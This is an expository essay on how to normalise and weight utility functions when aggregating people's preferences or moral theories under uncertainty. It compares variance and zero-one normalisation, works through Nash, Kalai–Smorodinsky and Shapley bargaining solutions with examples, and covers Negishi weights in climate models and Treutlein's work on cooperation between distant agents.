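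Variance normalisation breaks the tie between A and B in favour of B. Person 2 rates C exactly at their own mean, so C adds nothing to their variance, and the planner has to stretch person 2's utilities more than person 1's. The mean absolute difference and the deviation from the median preserve the tie because, with three equally weighted options, they are always four ninths and one third of the range, respectively. With four or more options, normalising by either measure can give a different result from normalising by the range.

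The result also depends on the weights. If A had a weight of 0.1 and B and C had 0.45 each, the standard deviations would be 0.30 and 0.33, and A would win.

Person 2's opinion of C decides between A and B here, although C is not in contention. If person 2 came to like C as little as A, their variance would rise to 2/9, and A and B would tie again. Börgers and Choo's invariance condition rules out this dependence. Defenders of variance normalisation can reply that person 2 would then have stronger preferences overall (B would be far better than both alternatives instead of one), so a unit on their scale should count for less. Whether we accept this reply depends on why we wanted to equalise anything.

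The measure also prevents a theory's influence from depending on how finely we describe the options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give an example with four options, which one theory values at 18, 16, 6 and 0 and another at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. Suppose we split the last option into two with no morally relevant difference between them, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right. If we count each as a full option, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence for no good reason. If the two new options share the old one's weight of ¼, both variances stay at 54. Zero-one normalisation avoids this problem because repeating a value does not affect the range.

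### The principle of equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord justify their choice by the principle of equal say. If an agent has equal credence in two theories, the theories should in some sense have equal influence over the agent's decisions. They aim to stay neutral about which theory is correct, so that an agent who is very confident in a theory does not regularly have to do things that are terrible by that theory's standards.

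The policy that halves average well-being and quadruples the number of people shows how an exchange rate can violate this principle. Suppose that average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds containing one person. *Moral Uncertainty* quotes a calculation by the philosopher Brian Hedden for a population that grows from 6 billion to 24 billion under the policy. If average well-being starts at 1, the policy lowers value by half a unit on the average view and raises it by 6 billion units on the total view. The agent must therefore adopt the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Suppose instead that the two theories agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people. Then the average view determines nearly all of the agent's choices, even if the agent considers it very improbable. Neither assumption is neutral, and we want an exchange rate between them.

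The principle is still vague, and people can use it to defend very different scales. Leicht (2023) proposes giving every theory the same total amount of value to distribute over the options, as in elections where voters divide a fixed number of votes between candidates, and also claims that this gives theories equal influence. A fixed total is meaningful only once the zero is fixed, since adding a constant to every option's value changes the total. To choose between such proposals, we need test cases or an exact definition of influence.

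### Theories of different shapes

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord test the scales on theories that distribute value over the options in four different ways:

- *Bipolar* theories sort options into two classes, with little or no difference within each. An example is a theory on which violating rights is wrong and everything else is permissible.
- *Outlier* theories rate most options about the same, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad. Sophie's utilitarianism, with its limits of ten billion lives, is of this kind.
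- *Top-heavy* theories rate most options near the top and a few far below.
- *Bottom-heavy* theories are top-heavy theories turned upside down.

Suppose there are ten equally weighted options, and each theory's values run from 0 to 1. The bipolar theory gives five options 0 and five 1. The outlier theory gives one option 0, one option 1, and the other eight ½. The top-heavy theory gives nine options 1 and one option 0, while the bottom-heavy theory gives nine 0 and one 1. The table shows how far apart each theory's best and worst options are after scaling, compared with the bipolar theory's:

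| Statistic equalised | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Mean-min | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2.24 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Deviation from the median | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Max-mean and mean-min again treat mirror-image theories very differently, and equal ranges again favour the theory that sorts options into two classes. The other three scales correct for this by giving the outlier theory a wider range, but they disagree about how much wider. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord do not think intuitions about such cases can settle the disagreement.

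Sophie's case shows how much this disagreement can matter. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in bounded utilitarianism, and a lie would save four people. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, by weight. Permitted and forbidden options are then two standard deviations apart, so the expected loss from lying is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is σ lives, the expected gain is 0.99 × 4/σ, so Sophie should lie if σ is below 198.

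Variance normalisation seems to give the right answer as long as σ is below 198 lives. Everyday decisions usually affect far fewer lives than that, but σ also depends on the extremes. If options worth plus or minus ten billion lives have a total weight of *p*, and all other options are close to zero, then σ is ten billion times the square root of *p*. This exceeds 198 when *p* is above about four in ten quadrillion, and Sophie must once again tell the truth to the murderer. If she equalised the deviation from the median instead, *p* could be as high as two in a hundred million before she had to do so. Variance is more sensitive to rare, enormous stakes because it squares the deviations. It is still an improvement on equal ranges, which ignore how rare the extremes are, but anyone who rejects equal ranges because of Sophie's case has some reason to prefer a statistic that does not square deviations.

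### Distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's first argument uses the earlier account of influence, which measures how far the values a theory assigns to the options are from the nearest assignment that gives every option the same value. We can imagine that every theory starts out indifferent between the options and has a fixed budget for moving them away from their common value, so giving theories equal say means giving them equal budgets.

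To make this exact, they treat a theory's values for *n* options as the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. Person 1 in the running example is the point (1, 0, 0), and person 2 is (0, 1, 0.5). The indifferent functions are the points whose coordinates are all equal, and they form a straight line. How far a point is from this line depends on what we mean by distance:

- *Euclidean distance* is the square root of the sum of the squared discrepancies. The value that minimises this sum is the mean, so the distance from the line is √*n* times the standard deviation.
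- *The sum norm* adds up the absolute discrepancies. The nearest common value is the median, and the distance is *n* times the mean absolute deviation from it.
- *The maximum norm* is the largest single discrepancy. The distance is half the range, as in the earlier argument for equal ranges.

Person 1's Euclidean distance is √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.816, and person 2's is √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.707. Under the sum norm both distances are 1, and under the maximum norm both are ½. The Euclidean distance therefore leads to normalising by variance, the sum norm to normalising by deviation from the median, and the maximum norm to zero-one normalisation.

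The Euclidean distance is proportional to the standard deviation, but not equal to it, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord state and *Moral Uncertainty* repeats. The standard deviation divides the sum of squares by *n* before taking the root, so person 1's distance of 0.816 is √3 times the standard deviation of 0.471. The error is harmless because *n* is the same for every theory. Multiplying each squared discrepancy by the option's weight would make the two quantities equal.

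The choice of Euclidean distance needs a reason, because the three definitions differ in how much they let a theory influence several options at once. Suppose there are very many options, and a theory that is otherwise indifferent uses all its permitted influence to raise one of them. If it raises two options equally instead, it can raise each by half as much under the sum norm, about 71% as much under Euclidean distance, and just as much under the maximum norm.

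Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord say that a theory has more influence if it departs from indifference on a second option as well as the first. This claim counts against the maximum norm, under which a second departure no larger than the first doesn't increase the distance from indifference. It is consistent with the sum norm and with Euclidean distance, as long as there are more than three options. It also fits infinitely many definitions between them, since we can raise the discrepancies to any power from 1 to 2, add them up and take the corresponding root. Powers above 2 work too, and the maximum norm is the limit as the power grows.

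Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer Euclidean distance because it is the only member of this family that treats all directions in the space alike. This property is mathematically elegant, but its moral relevance is unclear. A fair rule should give the same result if we swap the names of two options, and every definition in the family passes that test. Treating all directions alike also requires the result to stay the same under rotations, which mix the values of different options. A rotation could turn a strong view about one option into weaker views about many, and it isn't obvious why these should represent the same amount of influence. They concede that Euclidean distance is not obviously correct and that this argument alone does not establish variance normalisation.

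### What a little more credence achieves

In their second argument, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord define influence by its effect on decisions, borrowing the idea of voting power. A voter's power is the probability that their vote decides an election, if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Theories don't have one vote each, so they ask what happens when an agent becomes very slightly more confident in a theory.

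Consider a choice between A and B.

1. Before the change, the agent's weighted sum favours B by some amount *t*.
2. The agent raises their credence in a certain theory by a small amount *p* and lowers all other credences in proportion. The theory rates A above B by *d*. The new sum favours A if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which means that *t* must be smaller than roughly *pd*.
3. We don't know *t* in advance. If its probability density near zero is *h*, the chance that *t* is small enough is about *hpd*.
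4. If the decision does change, its value according to the theory rises by *d*. The expected gain is therefore about *hpd* × *d* = *hpd*².

A theory with twice as much at stake between two options is twice as likely to change the decision, and it also gains twice as much when this happens. The chance of a change grows with the gap, and the expected gain grows with its square. (The chance of affecting a choice between three options at once is of the order of *p*² and becomes negligible as *p* shrinks.)

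We now add this up over all pairs of options, weighting each pair by the probability that both options are available. If we want additional credence to have the same chance of changing a decision for every theory, the absolute gaps must have the same sum, so we have to equalise the mean absolute difference. If we want the same expected gain for every theory, the squared gaps must have the same sum. This sum is twice the variance, so we have to equalise the variance. *Statistical normalization methods* proves both results, and in each case no other normalisation works.

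In the running example, the gaps between person 1's utilities are 1, 1 and 0, and the gaps between person 2's are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sets add up to 2, so on the zero-one scale a small increase in weight is equally likely to change the decision whichever person gets it. But the squared gaps add up to 2 for person 1 and 1.5 for person 2, so person 1 can expect to gain more from the extra weight. Variance normalisation corrects for this by multiplying person 2's utilities by √(2/1.5) ≈ 1.15.

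Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to count the gain. A utilitarian cares much less about getting the right decision on a pinprick than on a policy that could kill a million people, so a definition of influence that counts both decisions equally leaves out something important. Voting theorists usually ignore such differences because they have no information about how strongly voters feel, but we have assumed that this information exists, so it seems right to use it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also find this argument more convincing than the one from distance.

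But counting the gain requires a unit, which is what the normalisation was supposed to provide. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord solve this by requiring the agent to measure each theory's gain on the same normalised scale that they use to choose. They call a method "self-consistently fair" if it gives every theory the same expected gain on that scale. This requirement affects the answer. If we instead measured each person's gain as a share of their own range, we would have to multiply person 2's utilities by 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 instead of 1.15. Someone who already thinks the ranges should be equal could reasonably prefer to measure gains that way.

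### The price of assuming ignorance

The theorem also needs assumptions about two probability distributions. One describes which decisions the agent might face, and the other describes which normalised theories the agent might believe and to what degree. Two of the assumptions are technical: the agent's weighted sums must have a smooth distribution, and the effect of a small change in credence must have a finite average. The other three express ignorance:

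- Swapping the labels of the options makes no difference to the probability of any pattern of weighted sums. Nothing is known in advance to be a better option than anything else.
- The probability density of the agent's weighted sums is positive almost everywhere, so a close decision is always possible.
- Whether one option is available is independent of which other options are available.

The independence assumption is false for real decisions, since the chance to tell a lie nearly always comes with the chance to tell the truth. The assumption about labels is even less realistic. On almost every theory that people take seriously, torturing a stranger for fun is wrong, so the weighted sum will almost never be close to a tie between doing this and going for a walk. A theory that ranks torture far below other options will have a large variance as a result, but a little more credence in it won't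 change any decisions about torture. Another theory may have its largest differences in utility on contested questions, such as how to weigh the interests of animals. Variance normalisation could give the two theories the same spread, yet the second would change many more actual decisions.

The best defence is that the scale should not depend on which theories are popular. Analysts of elections assume that all combinations of votes are equally likely, even though they know that some districts always vote the same way, because they want to evaluate the voting system. Similarly, variance normalisation gives theories equal influence before we know anything about the agent's beliefs. This is a coherent ideal of fairness. But theories with equal influence in this sense can still have very unequal influence over the decisions of an agent with settled beliefs, and Sophie's case seemed objectionable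 because of its effect on a real decision.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord conclude that variance normalisation is the best statistical scale because it is the only one that both arguments can support. This agreement is some evidence for it, but less than it seems, because the argument from distance leads to variance only if we choose Euclidean distance, and they give little reason for that choice beyond its elegance. The case for variance normalisation therefore depends mostly on the argument from expected gains, which makes assumptions about ignorance and self-consistency.

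### Whether a theory can be owed fairness

Sepielli objects to the whole idea of equal say, because a moral theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. He argues that if very little is at stake in a decision according to a theory, an accurate representation of the theory should reflect this, even if the theory then has little influence. How serious this objection is depends on what normalisation is for. The three claims that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish for people correspond to three possible aims for theories.

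A normalisation might describe how the theories really compare. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on this, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord deny that it does. One of their examples compares two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. Since the two agree completely about humans, saving a human life should have the same value on both. Variance normalisation does not give this result. Suppose human welfare has a standard deviation of 1 across the options, animal welfare has a standard deviation of 3, and the two are independent. The version that includes animals then has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2. After scaling, saving a human is worth less than a third as much on that version as on the other, so the objection succeeds here. *Moral Uncertainty* avoids the problem by first putting comparable theories on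 their shared scale, then normalising them as a group against the rest.

The second possible aim is to guide decisions even where a true comparison exists. Suppose an agent is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a theory that agrees about the value of lives but forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. On the natural comparison, the agent must not lie even to save billions of people. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find this perverse, and suggest preventing it by replacing the true scales with normalised ones. The motive is to stop tiny credences from controlling every decision, rather than to be fair to each theory. But normalising would overrule a comparison that the agent accepts, and would do so in ordinary cases too. A more direct solution might be to change how the agent responds to very small credences.

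The third aim is to reach a decision when there is no fact about how the theories compare. *Moral Uncertainty* illustrates this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Assuming that the two theories agree about the value of saving one more life doesn't give a consistent exchange rate between them. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life by the square root of its length. For a sixteen-year-old, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one. For a 64-year-old, it is 9 on the utilitarian theory and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 on the prioritarian one. The exchange rate would have to be 9 in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

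If there is no correct exchange rate between theories, a normalisation cannot misrepresent the stakes, and the agent still has to choose somehow. Giving each theory equal say is most plausible in this case, which is the only one in which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend variance normalisation. But Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) argues that methods which avoid real comparisons between theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a sequence of choices with lower expected value than the opposite choices on every theory the agent believes possible.

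Sepielli's objection does not apply when the planner is adding people's utilities, because people can have a legitimate claim to equal influence. Unlike moral theories, they can also misreport their preferences to gain more of it. But people also have a claim to be taken seriously when they suffer. Suppose Ann is ill and her options range from severe pain to comfort, while Bob's range from a dull afternoon to a pleasant one. If their utilities have the same shape, variance and zero-one normalisation both give the difference between Bob's worst and best options the same weight as the difference between Ann's. A planner who wants to give everyone an equal voice may accept this, but one who wants to add up well-being needs to know how much worse Ann's pain is than Bob's boredom, which no statistic of her preferences can measure.

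## Finding the weights and the outcome together

Zero-one and variance normalisation both set each person's unit before the planner adds the utilities and chooses an outcome. Bargaining theorists instead look for an outcome that everybody could accept, and derive the weights from it. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong calls zero-one and variance normalisation individual normalisations, because each person's scale depends only on their own utility function. In a collective normalisation, it may also depend on everyone else's.

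### The largest product of gains

John Nash published the best-known solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two people can have any outcome from a given set if they agree on it; otherwise they get a fixed outcome, the disagreement point. A person's gain is their utility at the chosen outcome minus their utility at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains, among those that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point. The same rule works for any number of people.

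In the running example, person 1's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, and person 2's are 0, 1 and 0.5. Suppose they get C if they fail to agree. A lottery with probability *p* of A and 1 − *p* of B gives person 1 a gain over C of *p* and person 2 a gain of (1 − *p*) − 0.5 = 0.5 − *p*. The product *p*(0.5 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.25, so they settle on a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B. Each gains 0.25. Person 2 gets the better odds because failing to agree would be less bad for them.

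This answer doesn't require normalising the utility functions, because rescaling them or adding a constant doesn't change which lottery is best. Doubling person 1's utilities doubles the product for every lottery. Adding a constant to them raises the utility of the disagreement point by the same amount as that of every lottery, so the product doesn't change.

### From a product to a weighted sum

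A planner who satisfies the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Nash's solution maximises a product, but it also maximises a weighted sum, with weights that come from the solution itself.

Let *d*ᵢ be person *i*'s utility at the disagreement point, and let *x* be a feasible outcome at which everyone gains. Assume that people can have any lottery over feasible outcomes, which makes the set of feasible utilities convex. Then *x* has the largest product of gains exactly when it has the largest weighted sum under the weights

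*w*ᵢ = 1 / (*x*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)

To see why, take another feasible outcome *y*, and let *r*ᵢ be person *i*'s gain at *y* divided by their gain at *x*. With these weights, the weighted sum of gains at *y* is *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ. At *x*, every ratio is 1, so the sum is *n*.

1. Suppose no feasible outcome has a sum above *n*. The average ratio at *y* is then at most 1. If nobody is worse off at *y* than at the disagreement point, the ratios are not negative, and their geometric mean can't exceed their average. Their product is therefore at most 1, so the product of gains is no larger at *y* than at *x*.
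2. Suppose instead that the sum at some *y* is above *n*. Mix a small probability ε of *y* into *x*. Person *i*'s ratio becomes 1 + ε(*r*ᵢ − 1), and the product of the ratios is roughly 1 + ε(*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ − *n*), which is above 1. So *x* did not have the largest product.

In the example, both gains are 0.25, so both weights are 4. The weighted sum is 4 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. The 25–75 lottery between A and B also gets 4, so it is optimal, but so is every other lottery between them. The planner therefore can't find the 25–75 lottery from the weights alone. It is the only one that reproduces the weights, because any other would give the two people unequal gains and hence unequal weights. Weights are self-consistent if they lead the planner to choose the same outcome that the planner computed them from.

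We can also read this as a normalisation that sets everyone's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the chosen outcome, so each person's unit is their gain from the agreement. Unlike the range or the variance, this unit depends on the chosen outcome, so we can't calculate it beforehand.

The same fact gives a short proof of Nash's main theorem. Nash required a solution to be efficient, to treat people alike when the situation is symmetric, to ignore changes of scale and zero, and to stay the same when unchosen options are removed. The last condition shares the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" with Arrow's axiom, but it is a different requirement because it keeps the disagreement point fixed and concerns only the final choice. Rescale a two-person problem so that the outcome with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No feasible outcome then has total gains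 above 2. If every pair of gains adding up to at most 2 were available, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1). The actual set is part of this larger one and contains (1, 1), so by the independence condition its solution is also (1, 1).

In 1986, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky also derived Nash's solution from a model of haggling. Two people take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is a small chance that the talks break down. As this chance goes to zero, the agreement approaches Nash's solution.

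### Dividing a cake

Which quantity the weights depend on matters a great deal. Suppose a planner divides one cake between two people whose utility equals their share, and neither gets any without an agreement. If person 1 gets *x*, the gains are *x* and 1 − *x*, and the weights are 1/*x* and 1/(1 − *x*).

With unequal weights, the planner maximises the sum by giving the whole cake to the person with the larger weight. That can't be self-consistent, because the other person would then gain nothing and have an infinite weight. So the weights must be equal, and the only self-consistent division is half each.

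A planner who recomputes the weights after every choice will not reach the equal split, however. Starting from 60–40, the weights are 1.67 and 2.5, so person 2 gets everything. Person 1 then has an infinite weight and gets everything in the next round. The whole cake keeps switching between them, because the person forecast to do badly is always given everything. The planner can avoid this by cutting the cake into a hundred slices and giving each one to whoever has the larger weight so far. The next slice then always goes to the person with less, and both end up with fifty.

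Suppose instead that each person's weight is one over their shortfall, the distance between what they get and the best they could have got. Person 1's weight is then 1/(1 − *x*) and person 2's is 1/*x*. There are now three self-consistent divisions: half each, everything to person 1, and everything to person 2. Someone who gets the whole cake has zero shortfall and infinite weight, so the planner gives them the whole cake again. The equal division is unstable, because at 51–49 person 1 has the larger weight and gets everything. This happens because these weights lead the planner to reduce the *product of shortfalls*, *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at the equal split and zero at the extremes.

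A commenter under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed shortfall weights for moral theories under the name "max-actual", as an improvement on zero-one normalisation. The comment included arguments that a self-consistent policy exists and that it is unique. For existence, we can list the policies that are optimal under the weights computed from a given policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies, under suitable conditions, that some policy appears on its own list. (One condition fails when a theory gets its best policy and the weight becomes infinite. Somebody else in the thread objected that a policy which is ideal for every theory would cause this trouble.)

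The argument for uniqueness compares two self-consistent policies, with utilities *u* and *u*′ and weights *w* and *w*′. Each policy is optimal under its own weights, so the sum of (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ′)(*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ′) over all theories can't be negative. If a theory's weight always falls as its utility rises, no term of this sum can be positive. Every term must then be zero, so the two policies have the same utilities. This works for Nash's weights. It fails for weights based on shortfalls, because a theory's shortfall shrinks as it does better, which raises its weight. The commenter later admitted the sign error and said the approach works with gains over a default, as in Nash, but found this less appealing.

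### Weights that make transfers unnecessary

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley looked for weights in a similar way. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967, final version 1969), he argued that an outcome is acceptable only if there are scaling factors under which it is both efficient and equitable. "Efficient" means that the total is as large as possible, and "equitable" means that people share the profit from cooperation fairly.

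The game theorist Robert Aumann describes the procedure. We choose comparison weights and pretend that people can hand weighted utility to each other like money. We then work out everybody's fair share of the total. If the original options can produce these shares without any transfers, we have a solution. If not, we try other weights.

With options A, B and C and disagreement at C, the largest total under equal weights is 1, which is 0.5 more than the total at C. Splitting this profit equally gives each person a gain of 0.25, which the 25–75 lottery achieves. If we double person 1's weight, the largest total is 2, at A, and the profit over C is 1.5, so each person should gain 0.75. Person 2 would then have a utility of 1.25, although no option gives them more than 1. Reaching this split would require person 1 to transfer utility to person 2, which is impossible, so we have to reject these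 weights.

With two people this always leads to Nash's solution, which Aumann lists as an instance of Shapley's. In larger groups, where some people could also cooperate without the rest, Shapley defines a fair share as a person's average contribution to the total when everyone joins the group in random order. Nobody has to know beforehand whose preferences are stronger, because the interpersonal comparisons are "implicit in the solution", in the words of the abstract of a later printing, *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988).

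The economist Takashi Negishi had used a similar idea for markets in 1960. He showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is one over their marginal utility of income (the extra utility they get from one more dollar). To find the weights, an economist can guess them, maximise the sum, and check what each person's consumption would cost at the resulting prices. If someone consumes more than they can pay for, the economist lowers their weight and tries again. The search ends when every budget balances, so nobody needs a transfer.

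Several climate models that divide the world into regions use such weights, including RICE, which William Nordhaus and Zili Yang presented in 1996. Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, and average consumption is $40,000 in one region and $2,000 in another. An extra dollar then adds twenty times as much utility in the poor region. With equal weights, maximising the sum would require enormous transfers from rich to poor, which might have little to do with the climate. Negishi's weights give the rich region's utility twenty times the weight of the poor region's. An extra dollar then adds the same amount to the weighted sum in either region, so no transfer improves it.

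In 2011 the economist Elizabeth Stanton criticised this practice because it holds the existing distribution of income between regions fixed, and because most people who use the models' results don't know about it. With the numbers above, a loss of 1% of consumption counts twenty times as much for a person in the rich region as for a person in the poor one. Defenders can reply that governments won't make the transfers anyway, and that a climate policy should be efficient in the world as it is. That is a reason to use the weights to predict or coordinate policy, but it doesn't show that the weighted sum measures welfare.

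Negishi's weights also show that self-consistency alone does little to determine the weights. If marginal utility diminishes, every division of a fixed amount of money maximises the sum of utilities weighted by one over marginal utility at that division. Only the requirement that people pay for what they consume selects one division, which depends on what they already own. The proposal in the thread under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* to give a dollar the same value on every moral theory has the same weakness, since it would justify whatever budget each theory currently has.

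### A scale on which two ideals agree

A more ethical argument for Nash's solution comes from Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*. Imagine that you have to choose for a group without knowing which member you are. A utilitarian maximises the average of everyone's expected utility, weighted by the probability of being each person. An egalitarian, in Garrabrant's sense, maximises the expected utility of whoever is worst off. (A commenter pointed out that this is closer to John Rawls's theory of justice than to what egalitarians in general believe.)

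Egalitarians, like utilitarians, need a common scale for utility, and on a bad scale each has a utility monster. For the utilitarian it is Cookie Monster, who gets enormous utility from every cookie. For the egalitarian it is Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything, so his utility barely rises above zero whatever anyone does for him. Because he is always the worst off, he gets nearly all the resources.

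Garrabrant assumes that we know the probability of being each person and the zero point of each person's scale, and that some outcome gives everyone more than zero. He then shows that there is a scale on which both rules recommend the same thing:

1. Find the outcome that maximises the average logarithm of expected utility, which amounts to maximising Nash's product if all the probabilities are equal. Changing someone's unit only adds a constant to their logarithm, so any units will do.
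2. Rescale everyone's utility so that this outcome gives each person exactly 1.
3. Near 1, the logarithm changes at the same rate as utility itself. If mixing in some other outcome could raise the average utility above 1, a small amount of it would also raise the average logarithm, which is already as high as possible. So the utilitarian can't do better.
4. If an outcome gave everyone at least 1 and someone more, the average would be above 1, which we have just ruled out. So the egalitarian can't do better either.

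In the running example, with zero at C, we multiply both people's gains by 4. The 25–75 lottery gives them 1 each. Option A gives them 4 and −2, and B gives them 0 and 2. All three have the same average, so the utilitarian is indifferent, while the egalitarian strictly prefers the lottery.

The post originally came close to overstating this result. Caspar Oesterheld asked in the comments whether any other outcome could satisfy both rules, and Garrabrant found that one could. Suppose that one person's utility can reach at most 1, while two others must divide something between them. If we give the first person a tiny unit, they are always the worst off, so the egalitarian accepts almost any division. We can then choose the other two units so that the utilitarian accepts the same division. The solution is unique if we also require everyone to end up with the same utility.

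This makes Nash's solution attractive to people who are drawn to both ideals. But the utilities are equal only on a scale that we construct to make them equal, so somebody who gains very little by any ordinary standard also ends up with a utility of 1. The real moral assumptions are in the probabilities and the zero points, which Garrabrant takes as given.

### Measuring gains against the best possible one

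In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected that Nash's solution can leave a person worse off when their options improve. Suppose two people get utility 0 each if they disagree, and they can agree on (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery over these. Nash's solution gives them 0.75 each. Now suppose (1, 0.7) also becomes possible. Whatever person 1 gets, the most that person 2 can get is at least as high as before. But Nash's solution now picks (1, 0.7), which has the largest product of utilities, so person 2's utility falls to 0.7.

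The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this. It sets each person's disagreement utility to 0 and their best possible utility to 1, then picks the efficient outcome at which everyone has the same scaled utility. Here, each person's scaled utility is 0.75 before the change and about 0.77 after it.

"Best possible" usually means the best that leaves nobody else below the disagreement point. In the running example, each person could then gain at most 0.5 over C, so the solution is the 25–75 lottery again. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that the two solutions always agree if people have enough money to compensate each other for any change, because the efficient outcomes then lie on a flat line or surface, as they do here.

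*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) counts a person's best outcome even if others would never accept it. Person 1 could then gain 1 over C by getting A, while person 2 could still gain only 0.5. Their actual gains must have the same 2:1 ratio, which gives a one-in-three chance of A, so person 1 does better because of an outcome that was never a realistic agreement.

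Treutlein also objects that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores how many people share a goal. Suppose two of three people want exactly the same thing, and there is one unit of utility to divide between their goal and the third person's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each goal half. The Nash solution maximises the product of all three people's gains, which includes the shared gain twice, so it gives the shared goal two thirds. A planner who wants every person to count will probably prefer the Nash solution.

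Armstrong's mutual-worth solution uses the same scale as Kalai and Smorodinsky's, but maximises the sum of the scaled utilities. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong explains the unit as the most you would pay to move from the default to a situation where you made all the decisions. For zero-one normalisation, the unit would be the most you would pay to take over from a nemesis who wants the opposite of what you want.

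In the running example, person 1 would gain 1 from complete control and person 2 would gain 0.5, so person 2's utilities count double. The sum is largest at B, where person 1 gains nothing. If C had been worth 0.2 to person 1 instead of 0, person 2 would still have the larger weight and B would still have the largest sum. Person 1 would then be worse off than without an agreement and would have no reason to take part.

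With the weights derived above, Nash's solution fits the idea of willingness to pay, although Armstrong lists it among those that don't. Its unit is the most that you would pay to move from the disagreement point to the outcome the group chooses. The mutual-worth unit compares the same starting point with an outcome that usually won't happen, but the planner can calculate this unit before finding the group's choice.

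### Who sets the disagreement point

All of these solutions need a disagreement point, and changing it can greatly change the result. If persons 1 and 2 would both get 0 without an agreement, Nash's solution gives A and B equal chances. If the disagreement point is C instead, person 1's chance of A is only 25%. The disagreement point could also be what happens if everyone pursues their own goals, or the choice of one person picked at random.

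If the disagreement point depends on what people do when talks fail, they have an incentive to make threats. Treutlein gives an example with two players. If both act in their own interest, they get 3 each, and the agreement that maximises the product of gains from there gives them 4 each. But the second player can commit to an action that would reduce the first player's payoff to −3 and their own to 2. If (−3, 2) becomes the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. The second player gains by threatening something they would never want to carry out, and the first gets less than the 3 they would have had with no threat and no agreement.

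The threat works by changing the weights. It lowers the first player's starting point more than the second's, so the first player appears to gain more from a deal and their utility gets less weight. Starting from (3, 3), both players gain 1 and their weights are equal. Starting from (−3, 2), the first player appears to gain 5.5 and the second only 2.75, so the second player's utility counts twice as much.

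Nash accepted such threats in a 1953 paper, which derives the disagreement point from the players' best threats. Treutlein doubts that rational agents should give in to coercion and that people can always commit to carrying out threats. A planner could exclude threats by choosing the disagreement point on moral grounds. Garrabrant suggests a default world that respects people's boundaries, in a sense yet to be worked out. But people disagree about what they are entitled to by default, so a large part of the moral argument would then be about where to set zero.

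A further problem in larger groups is that some members may do better by cooperating only with each other. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players could secure 5 each by leaving out a third. Nash's solution for all three gives those two only about 4.33 each and the third player 5.67, because they can help the third player a lot and get little in return.

### Bargainers and planners

Treutlein's paper on evidential cooperation contains the most direct argument against normalising first. It concerns agents so far apart in the universe that they can never interact. Some philosophers think such agents can still cooperate, because an agent who helps others gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same. The agents can't negotiate, so each has to work out alone which compromise to pursue. Treutlein proves that, if the set of results each agent can produce has a smooth boundary,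 the agents must all maximise the same weighted sum or miss a chance to make everyone better off.

Oesterheld had suggested using variance normalisation to choose the weights. Treutlein objects with a game in which two players have two actions each. The four possible results, which get equal weight in the variance, are:

| | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pursue their own goals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
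| Only player 1 changes course | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only player 2 changes course | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both change course | −4 | 2 | −2 |

The two players' utilities have the same variance, so variance normalisation leaves the weights equal and player 1 has to change course. Zero-one normalisation gives the same result, because both ranges are 4. Player 1 then loses 1 and gets nothing in return. A rational player 1 would refuse to take part, and player 2 would get nothing either.

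Treutlein therefore prefers solutions that guarantee everyone a gain, and suspects that any method that starts by normalising will have this problem. He considers Nash's the best candidate among bargaining solutions, because agents who have never met need a rule they can each discover independently, and one with a simple formula and plausible axioms seems a natural choice.

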